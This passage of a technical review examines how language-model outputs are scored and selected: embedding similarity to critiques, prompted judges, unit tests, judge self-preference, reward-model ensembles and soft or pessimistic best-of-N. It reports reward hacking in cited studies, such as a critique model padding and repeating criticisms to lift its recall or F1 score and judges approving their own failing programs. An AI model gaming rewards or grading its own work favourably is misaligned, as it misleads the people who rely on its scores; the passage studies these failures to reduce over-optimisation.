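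*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that embed both text and audio. Switching a text between affirming and negating a sound moved one model's text embedding only 12% as far as replacing the sound with another. If embeddings from text-only models behave similarly, a critique that says to leave out the old flame will lie close to summaries that include him.

Most of these tests compare two versions of the same text, whereas the 2022 scorer compares a critique with a summary. They don't settle how it behaves. For embeddings of length 1, two revisions $a$ and $b$ can differ in their similarity to a critique by at most

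$$\sqrt{2 - 2\,\text{sim}(a, b)}$$

which is 0.14 when the revisions have a cosine of 0.99. That could be enough to decide a close contest. But to produce the full difference, the critique's embedding would have to point exactly along the line between the two revisions, and nothing in the training of these models makes that likely.

### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection. They studied recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of two embeddings, the numerator of the cosine formula. With one common way of training these systems, the data determine the dot products but not the embeddings.

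If a user's embedding is $(2, 1)$ and two items' embeddings are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the predictions (dot products) are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first entries by three and dividing their second entries by three, then doing the reverse to the user's, changes the user to $(2/3, 3)$ and the items to $(3, 1/3)$ and $(3, -1/3)$. The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. Nothing in training favors one version over the other. Steck's team derived an extreme case in which every item has zero similarity to every other item.

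Their proofs cover linear models, and their experiments used simulated data. They expected similar or larger problems in deep networks but didn't test any. Even among linear models, a different training penalty makes the cosines unique, though the team left open whether these cosines capture similarity well. They suggested training on the cosine directly as one remedy.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that many modern embedding models already do this. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, stretching one entry and shrinking another breaks the constraint, so the freedom to rescale entries disappears. Bouhsine's proof overlooks special cases, such as embeddings whose entries are all the same size, but a large and varied collection is very unlikely to be one of them. Bouhsine also concedes that rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't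 help, because training has already fixed an arbitrary scaling of the entries.

The objection barely applies to the 2022 scorer, because Neelakantan's team trained its embeddings by comparing cosines, so rescaling an entry would have changed the training loss. The scorer's weakness is that its cosines, though well defined, reflect subject matter and wording much more than whether a revision does what the critic asked.

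### Possible repairs

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, so a user could ask for an embedding that emphasises what matters for the task. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the model that tied at 0.95 on the polar bear headlines was one of these. Frias also tried one model's full-length embeddings with the task prefix its developers recommend, and the model still separated agreement from reversal at a rate near chance. But these instructions were general-purpose, and one written for critiques might do better.

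Researchers have also tried to make embeddings more sensitive to negation. Cao gave more weight to the embedding entries that best separate paraphrases from negations, without retraining the model, and reported significant improvements. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Either method should help an embedding model distinguish "he lied" from "he didn't lie", but recognising that "remove the word committed" describes a text without that word is a different task.

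Another idea is to score the change from the initial summary instead of the revision itself. Let $f$, $y_0$ and $y_i$ be the embeddings of the critique, the initial summary and a revision, all of length 1. The cosine between the critique and the change is

$$\text{sim}(f,\, y_i - y_0) = \frac{\text{sim}(f, y_i) - \text{sim}(f, y_0)}{\|y_i - y_0\|}$$

The term $\text{sim}(f, y_0)$ is the same for every revision, so the numerator alone ranks revisions as the 2022 scorer did. The new denominator favours revisions that gain similarity through a small change, which could discourage a model from rewriting parts that the critic liked.

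There is some evidence that changes in an embedding have meaningful directions. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), the difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between pairs. The model was trained on images and captions, so the result may not hold for summaries. Even if it does, scoring the change doesn't solve the removal problem. Deleting "committed" moves the summary's embedding away from that word, but the critique contains the word, so the correct change may well receive a negative score.

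A more promising fix is to compare each revision with the text the critic wants instead of with the critique. A good revision should resemble an ideal summary whatever was wrong with the initial one, so removals and corrections are no harder to score than other changes. But anyone who has the ideal summary can train a model on it directly and has little need for revisions. A language model could draft the ideal text from the critique, but that draft would itself be a revision, so the scorer would be choosing the candidate most similar to another of the model's attempts.

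Comparison with an ideal text doesn't reliably detect factual errors either. In Adeola's test, the near-copy with one wrong fact almost always scored higher than a faithful text in different words. Adding the original post to the comparison wouldn't solve this. Across 1,600 summaries of news articles, the cosine similarity between article and summary had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, and 0.41 with ratings of relevance. Part of these correlations may come from differences between articles, which wouldn't help a scorer choose among summaries of one article.

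### Similarity as a training reward

Many datasets already include reference texts, and several teams have used similarity to those texts as a reward in reinforcement learning. This is a harder test of the similarity measure than best-of-N sampling.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to answer questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams and explain its answers. The main reward was the cosine between the model's explanation and one written by a tutor. Since all explanations in the dataset had fairly similar embeddings, the team subtracted from this reward the cosine between the model's explanation and an average embedding, which penalises generic text. The model also earned rewards for a correct answer, the right format and writing out its reasoning.

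Three language models then compared explanations from the different versions, and the team converted their verdicts into Elo ratings. The version with the similarity reward scored 1554, against 1507 for a reward based on word overlap, 1481 for a language-model judge and 1467 for the baseline. Its lead over word overlap implies that it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. No people rated the explanations, and the team accepts that a model could still game the reward.

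In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing Tibetan headlines similar in meaning to reference headlines. Language-model judges preferred its headlines to those of a model fine-tuned on the references, with a win rate 16.1% higher. But the embedding model covered several languages, so a headline that mixed Chinese with Tibetan could have scored well. The team therefore added a separate reward for staying in one script.

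Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained models using BERTScore as the similarity reward, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens in an answer and a reference. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to open-ended prompts from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a success. Training reduced the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 38.9% to 6.5%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 53.2% to 47.9%. Human raters did not find a decline in the larger model, whose success rate was 37.8% before training and 41.5% after.

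Similarity may not be the only problem. Fine-tuning the small model directly on the references, some of which were casual answers from Reddit, also reduced its success rate, to 14.6%. This suggests that many references were worse than what the model already wrote. The team also noticed that BERTScore varied little during training and that the resulting answers were often generic. A third reward, from a small model trained on human ratings of answers against references, raised the larger model's success rate to 70.7% according to GPT-4 and 51.0% according to the human raters.

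Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used human critiques as references. They trained models to compare two answers, critique them and then name the better one. Rewarding only the final choice encourages guessing, and they found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, so they added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from both critiques and assesses how well they match, without using embeddings.

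The team first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. An extra point can raise recall but never lower it, so the model learned to write many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse, another case of Goodhart's law. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that names the emotions in a video. That model listed many emotion words to increase its chance of a match, until the researchers penalised length.

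Wang's team switched to the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the model's own points that match the human critic's:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Unfounded criticisms lower precision, so the model no longer gains by making as many criticisms as it can. But late in training, it began repeating identical criticisms, which could raise its score. Suppose the human critic made three points and the model makes five, two of which match. Recall is 2/3, precision is 2/5 and the F1 score is exactly 0.5, which just misses the team's threshold for a reward. If the model repeats a matching point and GPT-5 mini counts it as another match, precision rises to 3/6 and the F1 score to 0.57, which earns the reward. The team responded by telling GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments first.

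Despite these problems, models trained with the F1 reward chose the better answer more often than models rewarded only for their final choice. The team also checked the measure on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini's verdict on whether a critique was sound agreed with the team's label 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, and 49% without one. A human critique is evidently a useful reference for judging another critique of the same answers, since both should make the same points. The 2022 scorer, however, used a critique as the reference for a summary, which should often say something different from the critique.

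## Scorers that replaced similarity

After the re-test, Scheurer and colleagues replaced similarity with the prompted judges. For code, a closely related team used program tests to choose among revisions. Most recent work uses trained reward models or much stronger judges.

### Asking whether the revision follows the feedback

The judge, called InstructRM, was the same InstructGPT model that wrote the revisions. Its prompt contains the Reddit post, the initial summary, the feedback and one revision, and asks whether the new summary incorporates the feedback. The model doesn't have to write an answer. The team took the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computed

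$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The division removes the effect of the probability the model gives to other tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.42 and "No" has 0.28, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6.

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so the team averaged the scores from five prompts written by a co-author who had not yet worked on the project. Two have the model answer "True" or "False", and two include a short definition of a good summary. The plainest prompt, which gives the texts and the question, had the highest win rate in the 2023 re-test, though the standard errors are too large to rank most of the prompts.

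A judge processes the critique and the revision together, whereas the similarity scorer embeds them separately. The judge can therefore connect "remove the word committed" with whether that word is still in the revision. It also has the post, which it needs to recognise an invented detail, and the initial summary, which shows what the revision changed. It may still use this information poorly. The judge is also asked only about the feedback, so a revision that follows the feedback but drops an important fact can still score highly.

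### What the judge added

The team tested the judge's choices on 500 posts that were not part of the scorer comparison. Human evaluators ranked the summaries, and crowd workers checked whether each one addressed the most important point in the feedback.

| Summary | Win rate against the initial summary | Main point addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Revision chosen by the judge from five | 69.1 ± 1.9% | 57.4 ± 2.2% |
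| Random revision written with feedback | 63.9 ± 2.0% | 49.6 ± 2.2% |
| Revision written without feedback | 59.4 ± 2.1% | 30.8 ± 2.1% |
| Human-written summary | 83.2 ± 1.7% | 74.0 ± 1.9% |

Selection added 5.2 points to the win rate and 7.8 points to the share of revisions that addressed the main point. If the errors are independent, these gains are about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. The judge had already beaten a random pick by two standard errors on a different set of posts, so the evidence for the judge is stronger than the evidence for similarity was.

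More than 40% of the chosen revisions still missed the main point. So did 26% of the human-written summaries, even though the annotators who wrote them had also written the critiques. Some of these misses may come from the 48-token limit or disagreement among the crowd workers, so even a perfect scorer might not get close to 100% on this measure.

### Training on the chosen revisions

As in 2022, Scheurer's team selected revisions to produce training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on up to 5,000 of the selected revisions and compared its summaries with the ones they had commissioned from annotators. On the finished system, they used the smaller reward model from the re-test, a version of the open language model OPT they had trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a summary was excellent.

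The table shows win rates against the commissioned summaries in two separate evaluations, with all training on 5,000 examples.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, one summary | 22.5 ± 1.6% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on initial summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on chosen revisions | 31.3 ± 1.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
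| InstructGPT, best of 64 by reward model | above all fine-tuned models | 45.1 ± 1.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on chosen revisions, best of 64 by reward model | not included | 50.8 ± 1.9% |

The team describes the last result as roughly human-level. Most of the improvement comes from selecting among summaries when the model is in use. Choosing from 64 summaries raised the fine-tuned model's win rate by 14.8 points, whereas fine-tuning raised the best-of-64 win rate by only 5.7 points. However, this selection requires the system to write and score 64 summaries for every post.

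The paper also says that training on revisions outperforms training on human summaries. The lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error, and 0.6 points in the second. It is safer to conclude that the two are about equally good, which is still surprising because evaluators clearly preferred the human summaries to the revisions. This may be because revisions are easier for the model to imitate. GPT-3's average loss per token was 1.37 on the revisions and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the revisions were closer to what it would already write.

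With only 100 examples, the model trained on revisions won 19.6% of the time, exactly as often as one trained on initial summaries and less often than plain InstructGPT. The 2022 success with 100 critiques was not repeated on the new data. The team again didn't fine-tune a model on randomly chosen revisions, so the judge's contribution to the trained model is unknown.

The source of the reward model's training comparisons mattered more than their number. The model predicted the team's annotators' preferences 73.4% of the time when trained on the team's own 5,000 comparisons, but only 68.6% of the time when trained on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset.

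### The Bayesian reading

Scheurer and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of the procedure. For a given post $c$, they define an ideal distribution in which better summaries are more likely:

$$p^*(x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x))$$

Here $R$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. Fine-tuning should bring the model close to $p^*$, but nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly. The team therefore samples from an easier distribution $q$ by having a model write a summary, a person criticise it, and a model revise it.

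A standard technique called importance sampling corrects for the substitution by giving each sample a weight of $p^*/q$. The team can't calculate $q$, so they assume it is the same for all N revisions. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

Suppose three revisions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so all three would contribute to training. With $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the weight of the highest-scoring revision approaches 1, and this limit is best-of-N sampling.

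An appendix gives the Bayesian version. The prior is the model's ordinary distribution of revisions, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, given the post, the initial summary $x_0$ and the feedback $f$. The evidence is that the revision is of high quality, with a likelihood proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\text{posterior}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x \mid c, x_0, f)\, \exp(\beta R(x))$$

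The full algorithm is a form of expectation–maximisation that alternates between sampling from this improved distribution and fine-tuning the model on the samples. Best-of-N replaces exact sampling in the first step. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target distribution of the same form, so the team sees the two methods as related.

Assuming that $q$ is constant drops it from the weights, which changes the target from $p^*$ to a posterior like the one in the appendix, because samples from $q$ with weights proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$ represent $q$ multiplied by $\exp(\beta R)$. The assumption looks crude, since some revisions are much more likely than others, but this change of target is its only effect.

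Taking $\beta$ to infinity is a bigger departure. The exact posterior would then contain only the highest-scoring text the model could write, which might score highly because of a fault in the scorer. Best-of-5 stays far from this extreme because it can make any text at most five times as likely. The derivation also works for any score, including cosine similarity, so it gives no reason to prefer one scorer over another.

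### Letting tests choose the revision

Programs allow a more direct check because a computer can run them. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short Python tasks with three unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on a given input and checks that it produces the expected output.

CodeGen, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, had failed some tasks in all 30 attempts. For each of these tasks, annotators picked one failed program, explained what was wrong and corrected it. A copy of CodeGen learned from 44 of these examples to repair programs using feedback, then wrote 30 revisions for each of 128 other tasks. For each task with at least one passing revision, the researchers kept a passing revision at random, which gave 78 training examples.

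Of all the revisions, 19% passed, and 61% of the tasks had at least one passing revision. If every revision had the same 19% chance of passing, almost every task would have had one that passed. The failures were therefore concentrated on tasks that the model could rarely or never repair, and a better scorer would not have helped with those.

After fine-tuning on the 78 programs, CodeGen solved 36% of 100 test tasks at the first attempt, up from 26%. Training on the annotators' own corrections gave 33%, and training on the dataset's reference solutions gave 22%. With 100 tasks, the three-point lead over the annotators' corrections could easily be chance. Chen's team suspects that the reference solutions did worse because they were less like what CodeGen normally writes. This matches the explanation for why human summaries were no better than revisions as training data.

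Unlike the other scorers, a unit test checks what the program does, so the program's wording and its resemblance to the critique don't matter. It also sets an absolute standard. Best-of-N always keeps a candidate, even when all of them are bad, but here the team discarded the 39% of tasks that had no passing revision, which left the hardest tasks out of the training set.

Wrong programs can still pass the tests, especially when there are only three tests. If one revision in 1,000 is correct and one in 100 is wrong but passes, about ten of every eleven passing revisions are wrong, and drawing more candidates doesn't change that proportion. Tests also don't show which of two passing programs is clearer or faster. Summaries have no equivalent test, so a model or a person has to judge them.

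### How well newer judges pick the best candidate

Language-model judges have improved greatly since 2023, but a judge that agrees with people across a whole dataset can still be weak at picking the best response to a given prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores over the whole dataset, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect scorer would have given.

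The formula for the gain from selection predicts a figure like this. The gain is proportional to the correlation $r$, so the share captured should be about $r$. The results for five other judges, on 500 of the prompts, fit this closely:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
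| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These judges are no longer the newest models, and the large gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 suggests these figures go out of date quickly. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality. Most of the responses came from different models or instructions, whereas ordinary best-of-N compares outputs from one model, which may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot with responses from a single model, the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain, but the pilot covered just 24 prompts.

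Ties explain part of GPT-5's weak result. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. InstructRM largely avoids ties because token probabilities vary continuously. When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 which of two responses was better, it captured 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%. The advantage didn't carry over reliably to four candidates. In a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the cost, pairwise judging did worse than scoring.

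Giving the judge a detailed checklist seems to help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two judges a list of criteria for each of 400 medical and scientific questions. On average, the answers the judges chose from four candidates scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and those chosen from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. A larger model graded the chosen answers on the same criteria, so the gains show that the judges can apply a checklist, but not that the checklist covers everything a reader would want. The grader was also a bigger version of one of the judges and may share its mistakes.

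Choosing from more candidates can also improve results with trained reward models. *C2* (2026) used two reward models to choose answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Going from four candidates to 16 raised accuracy from 41.4% to 44.4% with one and from 43.9% to 47.5% with the other. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicts its usefulness well for best-of-N, but less reliably for reinforcement learning.

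Picking the best of several candidates is harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents became less accurate when they had to find the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives. Some of this drop is unavoidable. A judge that ranks the sound version above any one alternative 80% of the time would rank it above all five alternatives only 33% of the time if its errors were independent.

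A judge can do worse than no selection, but the evidence for this is often weak. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge choosing from four answers picked a correct one 10.0% of the time, while always taking the first answer was correct 13.3% of the time. The test had 30 questions, so the difference was one question.

The same judge can also be more useful as a critic. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GPT-4o solved 48.7% of customer-service tasks without help. When a judge chose among five candidate actions, it solved between 47.3% and 53.8%, depending on the judge's prompt and whether the judge scored the candidates or just picked one. When GPT-4o revised its action in response to feedback, it solved 52.9% or 55.8%. Nearly all of the gain from revision came from telecom support, one of the three kinds of task, so it may not apply widely.

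### Length, style and a judge's own writing

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work found that language-model judges agreed well with people but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. Zhang and colleagues told their judges not to reward an answer for being longer. Length was a helpful guide for the short summaries of 2023, but it isn't one everywhere. When Landesberg added response length to the scores, it broke many ties and raised the share of the possible gain captured by 2.6 points on average, but it also made the scores 3.7 points less accurate about which of two responses was better.

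Models can favor their own writing even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. This was the most extreme case, and GPT-5 still judged about 97% of the tests correctly overall. On simple formatting instructions, most judges showed little or no clear bias. On medical conversations, self-preference changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, and it affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy.

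A model that misunderstands a problem may write a wrong answer and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, not because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the extra approval of its own answer as self-preference.

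Hiding the author's name does little to prevent the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in blind tests once they used a task designed to separate it from writing style and quality. The two results are compatible if judges respond to a familiar style. In the second study, judges also gave higher scores to choices labelled as theirs, whoever had made them.

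For best-of-N, a model's general preference for its own writing may do less harm than these results suggest. InstructRM judged five revisions written by the same model, but a bonus applied equally to all of them doesn't change which one is chosen. The bias matters if it favours the model's most typical outputs, or if the candidates come from several models. It also matters if the same model evaluates the finished system, because it would overstate the improvement.

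### Embedding similarity without the critique

Some recent methods still select by embedding similarity, but they compare the candidates with each other instead of with a critique. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, compute an embedding $u_i$ of length 1 for each candidate's final answer and take a weighted average $\bar{u}$. They keep the answer closest to this centre:

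$$i^* = \arg\min_i \|u_i - \bar{u}\| = \arg\max_i \; u_i \cdot \bar{u}$$

Because every $u_i$ has the same length, this is the 2022 rule with the centre in place of the critique. It works like a majority vote that can count "7 km" and "seven kilometres" as nearly the same answer. With the small model Qwen2.5 3B, the unweighted version averaged 57.0% on five sets of questions, compared with 51.6% for an ordinary vote and 53.8% for a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. With Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 56.7%, higher than voting at 53.6% but lower than the single answer at 58.3%.

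*ModeX* (2026) tested a similar idea on open-ended tasks, including summarisation. Selecting by embedding similarity among the candidates beat a single output, but was generally worse than selecting by the short word sequences the candidates shared.

Agreement is useful evidence when correct answers tend to coincide and wrong ones differ, but this may not hold for revisions of a summary. About half of the 2023 revisions written with feedback missed the critic's main point. When most of the candidates for a post miss it, the one closest to their centre probably will too.

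## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

Every scorer makes mistakes, and a rule that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate is highly vulnerable to them. Several teams have therefore changed the selection rule without changing the scorer.

### Capping the number of candidates

The simplest precaution is to stop drawing candidates before quality starts to fall. An invented curve shows how much this can matter. Let $u$ again be the share of outputs that score below a given one, and suppose that average quality at position $u$ is $Q(u) = u - u^{100}$. Quality then rises with the score until about the 95th percentile and collapses to zero at the very top. The earlier formula for the expected quality of the chosen output gives

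$$V_N = \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{N+100}$$

A random pick has an expected quality of 0.49. Best-of-10 reaches the maximum of 0.82, and best-of-100 is back at 0.49.

The best N differs between prompts, and finding it requires measuring true quality. A cap on N may also leave the pool too small to contain a good candidate.

### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, combining them should help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried the mean of the five scores, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

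$$s(y) = \bar{s}(y) - \frac{c}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(s_j(y) - \bar{s}(y)\big)^2$$

Here $s_j(y)$ is the score from model $j$, $\bar{s}(y)$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one candidate gets scores of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another gets 1.5 from every model. The first candidate has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, because of a single high score. The second has the higher minimum score. It also has the higher penalised mean with $c = 0.5$, because the penalty reduces the first candidate's mean to 0.52.

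Coste's team repeated the OpenAI experiment on over-optimisation with open models and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. In one version they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The team saw no over-optimisation when they scored each candidate by the ensemble's lowest score or penalised mean, but they did see it with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of four models usually did about as well as ensembles of five.

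Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch and built five reward models on each version. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time. Reddit summaries selected by an ensemble of models from different runs had a 90% win rate over unselected summaries, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single run and an average of 85.3% for single models. All three figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

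Eisenstein's team also found a problem with using the ensemble's lowest score for each candidate. Comparisons fix only differences in reward, so one model's scores for a prompt may all be ten points lower than the others'. That model then supplies the lowest score for every candidate, and the other models don't affect the choice. Choosing by the mean score doesn't have this problem. The team avoided it by adding a training term that pulls the two rewards in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

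No way of combining scores removes a mistake that all the scoring models share. When Eisenstein's team trained an assistant by reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Best-of-N can't change a model's outputs that much, but it would still favour candidates that were longer or written as lists.

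Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for models trained with a KL penalty. As more independently trained scorers are added to the ensemble, the outcome approaches the one their long-run average score would produce, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of scorers. Any bias in that average carries over to the outcome.

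### Soft best-of-N

Another option is to choose the winner by lottery, with better odds for higher scores. Soft best-of-N picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda s_j)}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is a random pick, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary "hard" best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the rule, but in that paper small values of $\lambda$ mean strong selection. The probabilities have the same form as the weights in the 2023 Bayesian account by Scheurer's team.

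With a fixed $\lambda$, enlarging the pool strengthens selection only up to a limit. The distribution of chosen outputs approaches the original distribution, with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(\lambda s)$ and rescaled. On the invented curve, with each score replaced by its position $u$, a $\lambda$ of 11 gives an expected quality of about 0.81 from a very large pool, where hard selection would bring it close to zero. Best-of-10 did slightly better at 0.82, so in this case soft selection protects against an oversized pool but does not raise the maximum expected quality.

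Unlike the hard rule, soft selection depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one scorer may work poorly with another.

A pool of five invented candidates shows the rule at work. The unfamiliarity column will matter later.

| Candidate | Score | Unfamiliarity | True quality out of 10 |
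|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 |

A random pick has an expected quality of 5.0. Hard selection picks A, which has a quality of 4. Soft selection with $\lambda = 1$ picks A 43% of the time, B 26%, C 16%, D 10% and E 6%, for an expected quality of 5.4. At $\lambda = 2$, A's share rises to 64% and expected quality drops to 5.2.

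### Hedging: setting the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues call the deliberate weakening of selection "hedging", and their algorithm HedgeTune calculates how much of it to do. Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes each probability at the rate $p_i(s_i - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is now the average score under the current probabilities. Expected quality therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\sum_i p_i q_i = \sum_i p_i (s_i - \bar{s})\, q_i$$

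which is the covariance of score and quality under those probabilities. While it is positive, stronger selection helps. HedgeTune looks for the $\lambda$ at which its average over many pools is zero. For the five candidates above, it reaches zero at almost exactly $\lambda = 1$. A similar condition sets N for hard selection, and on the invented curve it gives N = 10.

The method needs a set of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. Khalaf's team suggest getting the true scores from a stronger judge, or from a reward model that needs too much compute for routine use. Calibration happens only once, and selection then uses only the proxy score.

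In one test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single Reddit prompt and made the proxy misleading only among its top-scoring responses. Even with only the top 5% affected, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than hard selection, starting at around 50 candidates. They also trained small proxies on Coste's data, with 12,600 responses per prompt. Where hard selection over-optimised, a tuned $\lambda$ reached hard selection's peak without the later fall. Where a proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

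HedgeTune relies on the team's theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, which doesn't hold for every scorer. If there are more, the calculation could stop at a lower peak or even a minimum. HedgeTune also sets one strength for all prompts, although a faulty scorer may be reliable on some and misleading on others.

### Pessimism about uncertain scores

A pessimistic rule gives less credit to a high score when there is little reason to trust it. Huang and colleagues motivate this with a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal model's average true reward. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

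$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. $C$ measures coverage and is large when the original model rarely writes what the ideal model would. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second term grows, because there are more chances to select an output with a wrong score.

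Even with the best compromise for N, the shortfall scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the smallest shortfall that any method can guarantee scales as $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang's team also construct problems on which no choice of N improves on the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate. They attribute this to N controlling both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer.

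Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It gives each candidate the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{s_i - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the caution and the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, so an extreme score counts for much less than it does under soft best-of-N. The team proves that this rule attains the best possible rate, and that for a fixed $\beta$ its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as the pool grows.

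The experimental gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang's team drew up to 8,192 answers per GSM8K question from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy was 5.6% below that of a single answer under hard selection and 0.9% above it under the pessimistic rule. With two of the three stronger reward models, hard selection did slightly better than the pessimistic rule. The comparison used the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic rule but didn't tune N for hard selection.

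### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar candidates

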